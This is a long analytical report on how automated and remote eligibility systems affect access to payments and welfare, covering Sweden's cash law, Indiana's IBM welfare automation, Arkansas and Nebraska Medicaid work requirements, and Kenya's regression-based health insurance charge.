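In an emergency, the priority is for nearly everyone to be able to buy essentials for a short time. The Riksbank advises households to keep about 1,000 kronor in cash per adult. It has also agreed with banks, card companies and retailers on a way for people to buy food, medicine and fuel with a physical card and PIN when the internet is down for up to seven days. The target date was 1 July 2026, the day the cash law took effect. Offline cards could help millions of people in a power or network failure, but they would not help anyone without a bank account.

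To be included, people must be able to make every essential payment, every month. The new law guarantees, with exceptions, that they can buy food and medicine with cash, which they could already do almost everywhere. It does not help them pay rent or electricity bills in cash, because banks have no duty to accept such payments. The same reforms require banks to provide places for consumers to deposit cash and to offer businesses suitable services for obtaining change and depositing takings. These measures should help keep cash circulating, but people without a bank account cannot use the consumer deposit services.

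The financial regulator argued that some people who depend on cash would gain more from simpler digital tools and help using them. That may be true of an older person who finds a banking app confusing. It is less convincing for someone whose bank has refused them an account, or for a person with an intellectual disability who can hand a helper a 200-kronor note but should not share a card and PIN. The Riksbank's *Everyone must be able to pay* (2026) recommends standard ways to pay bills without an account, available nationwide. These would address the gap in bill payments more directly than the cash law does.

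On balance, the law suits emergencies better than inclusion, but even for emergencies it has an obvious gap, because it leaves out staffed petrol stations. The Riksbank had asked the government to include them, since people and essential transport need fuel in a crisis. The cost would have been low, because all the major chains already took cash at their staffed stations.

### The first month, and public services

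There is still little evidence on how the law works. *Ny lag att ta emot kontanter, men butiker nobbar redan sedlar* (Staunstrup, 2026) reported after one month that individual shops were already refusing cash. But its only example is one Coop shop, out of the chain's 800, that had stopped taking cash after repeated robberies and could probably rely on the safety exception. In a TT news agency report published by Dagens PS, a grocery trade body complained that the law does not define how great the danger must be for the exception to apply.

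These results don't show whether the law is working. One lawful refusal among 800 shops is not evidence that it is failing, and acceptance was already high before it began, with 95% of grocers taking cash in April. No authority monitors refusals, so researchers will have to rely on surveys like Svensk Handel's. That survey's sample includes only about 150 grocers, so its margin of error is roughly 3 or 4 percentage points either way, and it could easily miss a small change.

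Cash is becoming harder to get. Staunstrup reports that Bankomat had about 2,200 cash machines in 2014 and now has just under 1,200, and that withdrawals have fallen by almost 80%.

The law does not cover public services. The government's inquiry had proposed that staffed public counters should take cash too, but the police and the association of local governments opposed this. The government dropped the idea, saying that the inquiry had not specified which services it meant or how many people needed to pay for them in cash. Björn Eriksson, who chairs the campaign group Kontantupproret ("the cash uprising"), argues that the state should accept the same responsibility as grocers, and gives medical visits, vehicle inspections and passport fees as examples.

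Parliament took up part of this argument. When it passed the law, it also called on the government to investigate whether the duty should cover certain public services, according to the Riksdag's *The possibility to use cash to be improved*. The finance committee had agreed unanimously that an inquiry was needed, but there was no time to complete one before July.

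## Automated welfare offices in Indiana, 2007–2009

The US state of Indiana began automating its welfare offices in October 2007, a few counties at a time, and stopped after reaching 59 of its 92 counties. Researchers could therefore compare counties with and without automation, which they cannot do for Sweden. In the automated counties, people had to apply for benefits, and renew them, mainly through a website, a phone line and a fax number run by a group of companies led by IBM. The change affected three programmes for people on low incomes: SNAP (formerly food stamps), which helps them buy groceries; TANF, which pays cash to very poor families with children; and Medicaid, which provides health cover.

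### From a caseworker to a queue

The governor, Mitch Daniels, had some grounds for calling the old system America's worst. According to the Indiana Family and Social Services Administration's *FSSA releases details of new eligibility system*, the federal government fined Indiana more than $60 million between 1990 and 2002 for slow decisions on food aid. Officials also thought that close relationships between caseworkers and claimants invited fraud. But The Nation's *Want to Cut Welfare?* reports that 74% of eligible people received food stamps under the old system, which ranked Indiana 16th among the states. In the Los Angeles Times' *Indiana's bumpy road to privatization* (2011), advocates for poor and disabled people said that the waits were long but the benefits arrived reliably.

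In December 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM. The Office of Gov. Mitch Daniels (2006) promised the contract would save nearly $500 million in administrative costs. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to the contractors. State employees still made the final decision on each case. The plan kept an office in every county, but claimants lost their caseworkers.

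Each caseworker used to have a list of families, meet them in person and guide them through the forms. Under the new system, claimants faxed their papers to a processing centre, and software divided each case into tasks and placed them in a shared queue. Whoever was free took the next task. Callers reached a different person each time, and no worker saw a case through.

Indiana's system automated casework without machine learning. The software stored documents and distributed the work, while people answered the phones and judged the applications. No model estimated anyone's income or chance of fraud.

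IBM required people renewing their benefits to resubmit all their documents for scanning, instead of renewing them automatically from records the state already held. One missing or unreadable page could lead to a denial. Staff often treated an error or a missed call as a failure to cooperate, and denial notices did not tell people what they had done wrong. The backlog grew from about 11,000 documents in December 2007 to nearly 283,000 by early 2009, according to Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, cited in Wu and Meyer (2023), *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*. Eubanks also found that call-centre workers who had fallen behind sometimes recommended a denial just to make their decisions look timely. The applicant then had to appeal or reapply, and either could take months.

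Some of the people affected were seriously ill or disabled. Christina King, a working mother of three with diabetes, lost her Medicaid and could not afford insulin for seven months. She spent two days in intensive care. Dionna McGairk, who is deaf, could not get call-centre staff to understand the relay service she used for phone calls. Another woman missed her renewal interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer, and lost her benefits even though she had called to explain. In Muncie, people queued at the public library for help with the online forms, and librarians trained volunteers to assist them. These accounts do not show how many people the system failed.

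### The comparison between counties

The state automated welfare offices in 12 counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and 20 more in May 2008. It stopped expanding the system in January 2009. The federal food agency had recommended a delay because claimants were waiting too long, according to Government Technology's *Feds Suggest Indiana FSSA Halt Welfare Automation Pilot*.

Wu and Meyer used the unfinished rollout as a natural experiment, comparing enrolment in the 59 automated counties with enrolment in the others, both before and after the change. They left out the two most populous counties, which kept the old system and were too different from the rest for a fair comparison.

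Indiana deliberately left its largest cities until last rather than choosing counties at random, so the automated counties were more rural and had a higher poverty rate (12.7%, against 10.1% in the comparison counties). But food-aid enrolment in the two groups had followed parallel trends for 18 years, through several recessions and recoveries, so the difference-in-differences comparison is probably fair.

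The researchers had monthly benefit records for nearly 3 million people, linked to federal tax records, so they could see when each person joined or left a programme and how much they had earned beforehand. The table shows their estimates one year after automation. The last column applies each percentage to the number of recipients in September 2007 to give a rough idea of scale.

| Programme | Recipients in automated counties | Fall in enrolment | Approximate number of people |
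| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNAP | 251,000 | 15% | 38,000 |
| TANF | 36,000 | 24% | 9,000 |
| Medicaid | 352,000 | 4% | 14,000 |

We can't add these numbers together, because 88% of the people receiving TANF were in all three programmes. The numbers also leave out anyone who lost a benefit and got it back within the year.

In the first 12 counties, the share of people receiving food aid dropped by 10% within six months. Over three years, high-poverty counties lost a larger share of their food-aid recipients than other counties, by about 8 percentage points on average.

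Statewide totals would have hidden all of this, because the number of people receiving food aid in Indiana rose by 23% between June 2007 and June 2009 as the recession made many more people eligible. A count of denials, however, overstates the effect of automation. The Nation reports that more than a million people lost benefits or were refused them, and that denials were 54% higher than in the previous three years. Most of these denials would probably have happened without IBM, since there would have been about 650,000 at the earlier level and applications were also rising.

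The estimates for food and cash aid are more reliable than the one for Medicaid. Indiana automated whole regions at once, so neighbouring counties may not provide independent evidence. When Wu and Meyer allowed for this, the evidence for a real fall in food and cash aid weakened but did not disappear, while the three-year average for Medicaid was no longer distinguishable from zero.

### Why cash aid fell most

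All three programmes require recertification, a periodic check that recipients must pass to keep their benefits. In Indiana, TANF families had to recertify every six months and Medicaid recipients usually every twelve. SNAP households updated their details every six months, with an interview every six or twelve months. A system that loses documents does more damage when recipients have to submit them more often.

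The frequency of eligibility checks alone can't explain why the fall in TANF enrolment was six times the fall in Medicaid enrolment. If a faulty check wrongly removes 10% of the people checked, one check a year removes 10% of recipients and two remove 19%, which is less than twice as many. TANF recipients also had to report every change in income between checks, and they had less help with their paperwork than Medicaid recipients. Hospitals have a financial reason to help patients enrol in Medicaid, because the programme then pays the bill.

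Another possible explanation is that TANF recipients were poorer and had more trouble with any paperwork. Wu and Meyer tested this by following about 31,500 people in the automated counties who had been in all three programmes before the change. Over three years, the estimated fall among them was 10.1% for TANF, 4.5% for SNAP and 0.5% for Medicaid. The figures for everyone already receiving each benefit were similar, at 11.5%, 4.2% and almost zero. Because the same people were much more likely to lose TANF than SNAP or Medicaid, the differences must come mostly from the programmes' rules and the help available.

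Automation did not make families more likely to leave TANF if their case covered only children. These families had little income to document and no work requirements. Among cases that included an adult, the monthly exit rate rose by 1.75 percentage points.

### Losses at entry and at recertification

Enrolment can fall because fewer people join or because more people leave, and the researchers estimated the two separately. In the table, the entry rate is the share of people outside a programme who join it each month, and the exit rate is the share of recipients who leave it each month. The changes are averages over three years, in percentage points.

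| Programme | Entry rate before | Change | Exit rate before | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNAP | 0.85% | −0.055 | 5.9% | +0.74 |
| TANF | 0.18% | −0.029 | 11.0% | +1.05 |
| Medicaid | 0.52% | −0.036 | 3.0% | +0.04 |

The change in Medicaid exits is too small to distinguish from zero, so nearly all of the decline in Medicaid enrollment came from fewer people getting in. In the food and cash aid programs, fewer people got in and more people left.

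The people lost at each stage were different. Those who left SNAP in the automated counties had earlier incomes 7.9% lower than expected without automation, were 5.1% more likely to live in a household with a disabled member, and had been receiving food aid for longer. Recertification was therefore removing needier people than before. Among those who joined, incomes were 8.9% lower than expected and disability was 6.7% more common. The researchers conclude that the people kept out at this stage were relatively well off.

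Wu and Meyer suggest that paperwork deters two kinds of people. Those whose hardship is mild or temporary may decide that a small benefit is not worth hours on the phone. Those with a serious disability may need the benefit badly but be unable to complete the process. The first group are mostly new applicants, while the second are often already enrolled and have to recertify.

The average income of a programme's recipients can fall even when some of the poorest lose their benefits. Suppose a programme would normally have 120 recipients with an average income of $11,000. A new system keeps out five applicants who earn $30,000 each and removes five recipients who earn $4,000 each. The remaining 110 people have an average income of about $10,450. The programme appears better targeted at the poor, although five of its poorest recipients have lost their food aid. Indiana's figures had the same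 pattern. The average earlier income of SNAP recipients fell by 2.8%, which on its own would look like an improvement.

The evidence on recertification is stronger than the evidence on new recipients. For SNAP, all 14 measures of need pointed in the same direction, 12 of them clearly. The results for new recipients are harder to interpret because some had received benefits before. SNAP entries recovered after two quarters, probably because people who had just lost their benefits were reapplying. If those people were unusually poor, they would make new recipients look needier even if the system had not deterred anyone better off. In Medicaid, where automation barely changed exits and so led few people to reapply, the evidence on new recipients was mixed.

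The better-off applicants may also have been eligible. Overpayments in Indiana's food-aid programme fell sharply after 2008 compared with the rest of the country, so the system probably stopped some incorrect claims. But those figures cover the whole state and cannot show how much of the drop came from automation.

Other research also casts doubt on the idea that recertification hurdles remove the people who need help least. *Program Recertification Costs* (Homonoff and Somerville, 2021) found that later interview dates lowered the SNAP recertification rate by 22%. Most of the cases that dropped out soon returned, but a quarter stayed off the programme for more than a year. They were as needy as the average participant.

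### Debts and bankruptcies

Losing benefits also appears to have damaged household finances. Bhardwaj and Tabak (2023), in *Effect of Redetermination of Safety-net on Financial Distress and Local Crime*, used the same rollout to study credit records. In the automated counties, more unpaid accounts went to debt collectors, the amounts owed on them grew, bankruptcies increased and credit scores fell. Property crime also rose.

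*Welfare Programs, Eligibility Tightening, and Financial Distress*, a poster summarising work by Tabak and Bhardwaj, uses credit records from a representative 1% sample of US consumers. The analysis accounts for income and employment in each county, which makes it less likely that the results reflect only the recession. The results are plausible, since a family that loses its grocery money may stop paying other bills.

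But the study is unpublished, and the poster reports the direction of these effects without their size. The study also compares all consumers in a county, most of whom received no welfare. The results suggest that automation pushed some households into debt, but they do not show how much a typical family owed after losing its benefits.

### Recession, floods and IBM's defence

IBM blamed the 2008 recession, that year's floods and a surge of applications for a new state health plan. Applications for assistance did rise, by 26% between 2007 and 2009, according to the Indiana Family and Social Services Administration's *Budget Committee Presentation* (2010). The share of pending applications past their deadline rose from 23% in June 2007 to 44% in June 2009.

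But the recession also affected the counties that kept their caseworkers, and unemployment followed similar trends in both groups. A recession should increase enrolment. Enrolment in the first 12 counties had already fallen by April 2008, before the floods. When Wu and Meyer left out the 26 worst-flooded counties, their results hardly changed.

The researchers also looked at programmes that IBM did not run. Enrolment in Social Security and Medicare, the federal pension and health programmes for older people, barely differed between the two groups of counties. But enrolment in Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for poor people who are old or disabled, fell by 2–3% in the automated counties. The two groups may have been changing in different ways for other reasons, although the researchers suggest that caseworkers had been telling people about the benefit and no longer could.

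Comparisons with other states support the main result. Trends in the border counties of neighbouring states were very similar to those in Indiana's unautomated counties. The researchers also built a "synthetic Indiana", a weighted mix of other states whose food-aid enrolment had matched Indiana's before the reform. At the worst point, the real Indiana had about 10% fewer food-aid cases than the synthetic one.

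The study shows that the recession and floods cannot explain why people in automated counties lost benefits more often than people elsewhere. The recession may still have made the system worse by overloading its call centres, and the study doesn't show how automation would have worked in a quieter year.

When Daniels cancelled the contract, he called the project a "flawed concept", but in court the state later blamed IBM's poor performance. Anne Murphy, who ran the welfare agency, had told lawmakers that the system provided too little face-to-face contact, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Official admits welfare privatization lacks personal touch*. The effects of bad design and bad execution cannot be separated in the data, because strict rules, lost documents and the loss of caseworkers all arrived together. Texas had cancelled a similar project in 2007 after its contractor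 wrongly ended health cover for thousands of children, so Indiana had warning that the design was risky.

### Local staff return

In January 2010 the state began moving to what it called a hybrid system. Claimants could still apply online or by phone, but local offices again handled their cases. In the first ten counties, the agency moved 20 caseworkers back to local offices and redirected calls there from the call centres, according to an Associated Press report relayed by masson.us. The state also took over management of the project and promised to track documents better. By December 2010 the hybrid covered 37 of the 59 automated counties.

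The agency's regional figures provide a rough test of how much this helped. The table shows the total number of late applications in each group of regions.

| Regions | Late, December 2009 | Late, November 2010 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moved to the hybrid during 2010 | 7,818 | 1,151 | −85% |
| Still automated | 7,409 | 1,661 | −78% |
| Never automated | 10,792 | 4,238 | −61% |

The backlog fell only slightly more in regions where local staff had returned than in the others. One of the hybrid regions had switched only in September, so it had little time to improve. More staff probably helped everywhere, since the agency had 19% more people processing applications in the 2010 budget year than in 2008.

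Accuracy also improved before most counties had the hybrid. In May 2009, 14.5% of the food-aid denials and terminations that auditors checked were wrong. A year later, when only one region had switched, the figure was 2.5%, below the national average of 7.6%. Bringing back local staff may well have helped people whom the remote system served badly, but these figures do not show that it caused most of the recovery.

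Enrolment followed a similar pattern. The gap in food-aid enrolment between the affected counties and the others began to narrow in 2009, around the time IBM agreed to a plan to correct its failures. Four years after the state scrapped the automated system, enrolment in the affected counties was still about 3% lower, but a gap that small could be due to chance.

The gap in TANF had widened to 27% after two years and had disappeared after six, but not necessarily because the families who lost cash aid got it back. Adults in Indiana can receive TANF for only 24 months in their lives, so most of those families would have left the programme by then anyway.

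Medicaid enrolment remained about 2% lower. Wu and Meyer see this as a sign of lasting harm. It could be, because someone who gives up on an application may never try again. But the statistical evidence for the Medicaid effect was already borderline. The automated counties also moved to the hybrid before the others, so the later gap may partly reflect differences between the hybrid and the old system.

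### The contract in court

Indiana and IBM sued each other in 2010. Two years later a trial judge ruled that the state had not proved a serious enough breach of contract and ordered the state to pay IBM $52 million. "Neither party deserves to win this case," he wrote, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *State must pay $52M over terminated welfare contract*.

The state's supreme court reversed the main finding in 2016. According to the Indiana Office of Court Services' summary of the ruling, *State v. International Business Machines Corp* (2016), IBM had repeatedly missed the contract's deadlines for processing cases and had admitted performing poorly. The court rejected the recession, the floods and the new health plan as excuses because the contract gave IBM ways to deal with them. The court was deciding who had agreed to bear those risks, so its ruling does not settle how much of the delay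 these events caused.

Under the final award, set out in the Indiana Supreme Court's *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (2019), IBM owed the state $128 million in damages, or $78.2 million after subtracting what the state owed IBM. Of the damages, $125 million covered the extra cost of moving to the hybrid system. One judge dissented from that part, arguing that Indiana had bought a cheap remote system and was charging IBM for a more expensive one with local staff. The claimants were not parties to the case, and the damages went to the state.

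## Online-only work reporting for Medicaid in Arkansas, 2018

In June 2018 Arkansas became the first US state to require some Medicaid recipients to prove that they were working, or had a good reason not to be, to keep their coverage. Indiana had usually checked its recipients once a year, but Arkansas required monthly reports and, for most of 2018, accepted them only through a website.

The rule covered adults aged 30 to 49. They had to complete 80 hours a month of work, job search, training or community service, or qualify for an exemption, for example because of pregnancy, disability, full-time study or caring for a child (Sommers, Goldman and colleagues, *Medicaid Work Requirements*, 2019). Anyone who did not comply, or did not report, for three months within a year lost their cover.

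Arkansas began removing people from Medicaid in August, as soon as anyone could have missed three months of reporting. By the end of December, about 18,000 people had lost their cover. That was one in four of those subject to the rule, according to *Pain But No Gain*, a report by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposes such requirements. A federal judge halted the work requirement in March 2019.

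### Where people dropped out

The state first searched its own records for evidence of a job or a disability, so about two-thirds of enrollees did not have to report. Coverage losses therefore fell mainly on the remaining third. If a quarter of everyone subject to the rule lost coverage, that would be roughly three-quarters of the people who had to report, although the two figures come from different months and may not describe exactly the same group.

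A 35-year-old cook working 25 hours a week would easily have met the requirement. But if her wages were missing from the state's records, she would have had to read the state's letter, realise that it applied to her, get online, enter her hours, and do it again the next month to keep her cover. Sommers and colleagues asked low-income Arkansans about several of these steps.

| Step | Survey result | Who answered |
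| --- | --- | --- |
| Hearing about the rule | 33% had heard nothing | People aged 30–49 with Medicaid or similar subsidised cover |
| Knowing whether it applied | 44% were unsure | The same group, plus uninsured people of that age |
| Reporting regularly | 49% did so | People whom the state had told to report |

Some of those who were unsure did not need to know, because the state had already exempted them. The 49% figure may be too high. It is hard to reconcile with the number of people who lost coverage, and respondents may have overstated how often they reported.

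Among people who didn't report, 40% said they didn't think they met the requirement, the most common reason. All 22 of these people did meet it, judging by their other answers. Another 32% had no internet access, and 18% found the reporting confusing. These percentages are rough because they come from only about 55 people.

People who missed one report tended to keep missing them. The Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, calculated that 58% of those who did not comply in the first month also failed to comply in the next two and lost their coverage. If people had missed reports at random, with a 30% chance each month, only 9% would have missed the next two. Many of those who kept missing reports probably never knew they had to report, or had no way to do it. Among people who complied at first, 5.6% fell out of compliance each month, though a single lapse would not end their coverage.

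### The comparison with other states

Sommers and colleagues ran a telephone survey in November and December 2018 to find out how many people ended up uninsured. They interviewed 3,004 low-income citizens aged 19 to 64, about half in Arkansas and the rest in Kentucky, Louisiana and Texas, where no work-reporting rule was in force. They compared the answers with those of 2,951 people they had surveyed in 2016.

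The rule applied to one age group in one state, so the researchers could compare that group both with other age groups in Arkansas and with people of the same age in other states. The table shows the share of people without insurance.

| Group | 2016 | 2018 | Change, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arkansas, aged 30–49 | 10.5% | 14.5% | +4.0 |
| Arkansas, other ages | 12.3% | 13.1% | +0.8 |
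| Other states, aged 30–49 | 16.2% | 16.2% | 0 |
| Other states, other ages | 17.4% | 20.2% | +2.8 |

In Arkansas, the uninsured rate rose 3.2 percentage points more among people aged 30 to 49 than among other ages. In the comparison states, it rose 2.8 points less among people aged 30 to 49 than among other ages. That is a difference of 6.0 points, or 7.1 after adjusting for sex, education and other traits. This method, called a triple difference, removes the effect of anything that affected all Arkansans equally, or everyone aged 30 to 49.

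The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 13.6 points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Almost half of the unadjusted estimate comes from the rise among other age groups in the other states, which may be unrelated to how insurance would have changed in Arkansas. But simpler comparisons also show a rise. The researchers estimated a rise of 5.9 points when they looked only at people aged 30 to 49. *The Impact of Arkansas Medicaid Work Requirements on Coverage and Employment* (2025), which used national survey data, found a rise of 4.4 points overall and 7.4 among people below the poverty line.

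Sommers and colleagues estimated that Arkansas had 140,000 low-income adults in the affected age group. The state had by then reported removing nearly 17,000 people from Medicaid, equal to 12% of that group. This is close to the 13-percentage-point fall in Medicaid and similar coverage in the survey.

The rule had no detectable effect on employment. The estimate was a fall of 1.1 points, with a range from −8.7 to +6.5, which is too wide to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. But there was little room for improvement. In 2017, before the rule, 42% of the target group worked at least 20 hours a week, 39% reported a disability and 15% had another qualifying activity or exemption. Only about 3% had none of these. (That may be too low, because the state might not have accepted every disability that people reported over the phone.)

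Sommers, Chen and colleagues, in *Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas*, repeated the survey in late 2019 and still found no gain in employment. By then the uninsured rate in the target group had fallen to 12.5%, and they concluded that most of the coverage losses had reversed after the court order. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities states that very few of the people removed regained coverage the next year. Both could be true, because the survey interviewed different people each year. The uninsured rate could fall because others joined or stayed in Medicaid, while many of the 18,000 people removed remained outside the program.

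Among Arkansans aged 30 to 49 who had lost Medicaid or similar coverage in the previous year, 56% had put off care because of cost, 64% had delayed taking medicines and half had serious trouble with medical debt. These rates were significantly higher than among people who stayed covered. But some people lost coverage for reasons other than the work rule, and those who lose insurance may already have had more money trouble.

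### The website and the work rule

No state had the same rule with a paper form or a phone line, so the data don't show how much of the effect came from the website and how much from the rule. Nearly all of the target group already qualified, which suggests that few people lost coverage because they were not working and that most of the harm came from having to report.

The website was only part of that burden. A phone line would have helped people without internet access and perhaps some of those who found the reporting confusing, but it would not have helped people who had never heard of the rule or who wrongly believed they did not qualify and so had nothing to report.

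Arkansas added the option to report by telephone in late December 2018, too late for the 18,000 people who had already lost coverage. The judge stopped the programme about three months later, and nobody appears to have measured what the telephone option changed.

### Renewal without a form

A state can also automate its checks without asking people to do anything. In an automatic renewal, which officials call *ex parte*, the state uses wage records or food-aid files to check who is still eligible, renews everyone it can confirm, and sends forms only to the rest.

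This became urgent in 2023, when the pandemic emergency ended and more than 90 million people had to renew their Medicaid for the first time in three years. According to Luke Farrell's *Lessons from Pandemic Medicaid Automation for Work Requirements*, about 70% of those who lost coverage in the first months had not completed the paperwork. Federal law required every state to attempt automatic renewal, but in July 2023 Oregon renewed 86% of people automatically and Pennsylvania renewed under 5%.

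Farrell belonged to a six-person team from the US Digital Service, a federal technology unit, that helped eight states repair their systems. He and four colleagues, including Herd and Moynihan, later compared four of those states with the rest of the country. They estimated that the team's help raised automatic renewals by 21.6 percentage points and all renewals by 7.7 points, and cut denials over paperwork by 8.3 points.

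About two-thirds of the extra automatic renewals therefore probably went to people who would have renewed anyway but were spared a form, and the other third to people who would otherwise have lost cover. These are large gains for such a small team, although Farrell was evaluating his own project, and a state that already has a good system should expect smaller gains because it has less room to improve.

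The team also found serious errors in the software. Some programs calculated annual income by multiplying quarterly income by 12. A person who earns $4,000 a quarter would be recorded as earning $48,000 a year instead of $16,000, which would put a single adult far over the limit. Other programs rejected children because their parents were ineligible. Such an error affects everyone in the same position at every renewal until someone finds and fixes it. Farrell does not estimate how many people lost coverage because of these errors.

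Automatic renewal can also keep people on Medicaid when their income has risen since the last wage record, so the government takes on part of the risk of error that recipients would otherwise bear.

### The national requirement

A federal law passed in 2025 will bring Medicaid work requirements to most of the country from 1 January 2027. They will apply to nearly 20 million people, mainly low-income adults without children at home, who are covered because their states chose to expand Medicaid. People aged 19 to 64 must do 80 hours a month of work, community service or a work programme, study at least half-time, or earn at least $580 a month. Parents of children aged 13 and under, pregnant women and people who are "medically frail" are among those exempt.

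Under the law, states will check people when they apply and at each renewal, rather than requiring a monthly website report as Arkansas did. Renewals will come twice a year instead of once. If a state cannot confirm someone's status from its records, it must tell them what it needs, and they have 30 days to provide it, according to PBS's *As states face stricter Medicaid work requirements, Nebraska is an early test*.

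Many states have asked for more time. On 13 November 2026 CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, let states postpone denials and removals until the end of June 2027, though they must still carry out the checks. States have until 11 December to decide whether to postpone. By late November about a dozen had said they would, according to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026), while Iowa planned to go ahead on 1 December. The Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, want to repeal the requirement, but President Trump could veto a repeal.

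CMS has urged states to check existing data before asking anyone for documents. Governing's *Medicaid Work Requirements Are Becoming an IT Challenge for States* (2026) reports that state agencies are spending millions on eligibility systems and verification tools. Some still run on decades-old software.

States also differ in what proof they want. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *The New Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Are Here* (2026) reported in May that 29 of 43 states surveyed planned to let people simply declare that they qualified. Federal rules issued in June allow states, during 2027, to take someone's word that they are too frail to work, but at least six states will demand documents immediately, according to Fortune's *Trump's new Medicaid rules will kick in, and GOP states are tougher* (2026). Documents such as a doctor's note are hard to get for people who have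 no insurance to pay for the visit.

The Congressional Budget Office expects the policy to leave 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034. KTLO's *Arkansas, Missouri Medicaid rolls could shrink under new work rules* reports an Urban Institute projection that 19–37% of affected people who already work could lose cover over paperwork. Arkansas's experience is an imperfect guide to these losses. Brookings' *How would implementing an Arkansas-style work requirement affect Medicaid enrollment* notes that unemployment there was 3.7% or lower while the rule was in force, and in a weaker economy fewer people would have jobs that a state could find in its records.

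The same law tightened work rules for food aid, and the number of people receiving SNAP fell by 14% between June 2025 and August 2026, faster than forecasters expected. The number fell by about half in Arizona, and state officials blamed their own trouble applying the new rules. These are before-and-after counts with no comparison group.

### Nebraska's early start

Nebraska began applying the Medicaid work requirement to new applicants on 1 May 2026 and to existing recipients on 1 July. About 70,000 people are subject to it. The state owns its eligibility system, and its Medicaid director, Drew Gonshorowski, says in Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026) that the state can confirm about 74% of people without asking them for anything. It checks for monthly income of at least $580. To identify people too ill to work, it combines diagnosis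 codes with signs of severity, such as a hospital stay or an order for a wheelchair. As he describes it, the process applies fixed rules to existing records and needs no machine learning.

If the 74% rate applied to everyone, about 18,000 people would still have to prove their status themselves. Nebraska sent 75,000 letters and 38,000 text messages, but people remained confused. A Tradeoffs producer who tested the helpline waited about half an hour and lost the connection once.

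By September, at least 1,090 people had lost cover or failed to get it because of the new rule, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026), whose author opposes such rules. Of those who lost cover at renewal, 92% had not provided the information the state asked for. Another 4,434 applicants failed to enrol for "any other reason", which the state has not explained.

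Nebraska calls the rollout very successful. According to state figures in NPR's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026), 86% of affected applicants met the requirement or were exempt, and 93% of existing recipients kept their coverage. The loss is much smaller than in Arkansas, but these figures cover only the first renewals, and people will face another check every six months. It is also unclear how many of the 92% were entitled to stay covered. Someone who ignores a request for documents may have a job, be too ill to work, or know that she does not qualify. An independent survey helped answer that question in Arkansas, but Nebraska has none so far.

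Eli McCreary, a 64-year-old in Omaha with kidney cancer, diabetes and lung disease, told NPR that a hospital said he was no longer insured. A call-centre worker then told him he had not met the work requirement. He cancelled a scan and delayed an appointment with a cancer doctor by a month. It is unclear why the diagnosis codes did not protect him, though his cancer diagnosis was recent.

Gonshorowski plans to watch the number of appeals for signs that the state is removing people wrongly. This is a weak signal, like the lack of complaints about India's cancelled ration cards, because people who never understood the first letter may not appeal their removal.

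### The case for the requirement

Supporters believe the rule will push people towards jobs and out of poverty. Gonshorowski hopes to use the new data to refer people to job programmes. The Paragon Health Institute (2025), a think tank, argues that a work requirement for able-bodied adults without young dependents would make Medicaid more affordable and refocus it on the most vulnerable patients. Supporters expect savings of about $300 billion over ten years.

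Some evidence supports the claim about jobs. Earlier studies of work requirements in food and cash aid found modest, short-lived increases in employment, but no increase in income. Federal and state officials argued that Arkansas needed a longer trial. The follow-up survey took place 18 months after the rule began, but the rule was in force for only about ten of those months, so the survey can't establish what a permanent requirement would do.

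The Arkansas evidence makes the savings harder to defend. If only about 3% of the target group failed to qualify, a state that identified everyone correctly would remove very few people and save little. Arkansas removed a quarter of those subject to the rule. The share who fail to qualify may be higher elsewhere. In Nebraska, about a third of non-elderly adults on Medicaid who are not disabled neither work nor attend school, according to KFF figures cited by ABC News (2026), although some of them will be ill or caring for children. But as states get better at confirming who qualifies, the savings will depend more on how many people do not qualify.

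## Kenya's machine-learning charge for health insurance, 2024–2026

About 83% of Kenya's workers are in the informal economy, where farmers, traders and day labourers have no payslips, so Kenya cannot check most people's income against wage records as Nebraska can. Since October 2024 a government agency, the Social Health Authority, has used a machine-learning model to estimate what these workers earn and has billed them for health insurance based on that estimate.

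The Authority replaced the National Hospital Insurance Fund, which deducted contributions from salaries and which informal workers could choose to join for KSh 500 (about $4) a month. Enrolment is now compulsory, and members of the old fund had to register again. *The Social Health Insurance Regulations, 2024* (Kenya Gazette, 2024) require each household to pay 2.75% of its income, with a minimum of KSh 300 a month. Employers deduct this from salaries. Informal households pay annually, based on the income that a "means testing instrument" predicts. The government pays for households that the instrument identifies as destitute.

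People who register but do not pay can still use basic services at local clinics and have a right to emergency treatment. They need paid-up insurance for most other hospital care.

### From questionnaire to bill

The charge is based on a proxy means test, which estimates how well off a household is from easily observed things, such as its roof and toilet. Economists at the World Bank helped formalise the method in the 1990s, and governments have mostly used it to decide who gets a benefit. There, an error matters only if it puts a household on the wrong side of the cut-off. Kenya uses the estimate to set a price, so every error changes what a household is charged.

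Households answer the questions on a phone or online, often with help from a community health promoter, one of about 100,000 government volunteers. The questions cover living conditions and possessions, including the source of drinking water, the material of the walls, and whether the family owns a radio or a bicycle. The Authority says it also tries to fill in some answers from government databases.

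The model turns the answers into 43 variables. Its designers fitted it to a 2021 national survey of about 17,000 households, which recorded these traits and what each household consumed. They used consumption because people tend to report spending more accurately than income. But consumption usually includes food that a family grows and eats, and the family cannot use that food to pay a premium.

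The method is linear regression, one of the simplest forms of machine learning. It gives each variable a weight, chosen so that the weighted sums fit the survey households as closely as possible. The regulations print the formula, which in simplified form is:

log(income per person) = a + b × (household traits) + c × (individual traits) + error

The formula uses one set of weights for towns and another for the countryside. It predicts a logarithm, so each answer raises or lowers the estimate by a percentage.

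Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026) illustrates the overcharging with an invented farming couple in Murang'a County who have two children and earn KSh 11,000 a month. A phone adds KSh 2,970 to their estimated income, electricity adds 2,139 and a radio adds 1,234, while their iron roof subtracts 1,710 and their well subtracts 781. From all their answers, the model predicts an income of KSh 18,500, so they would pay about KSh 509 a month instead of 303.

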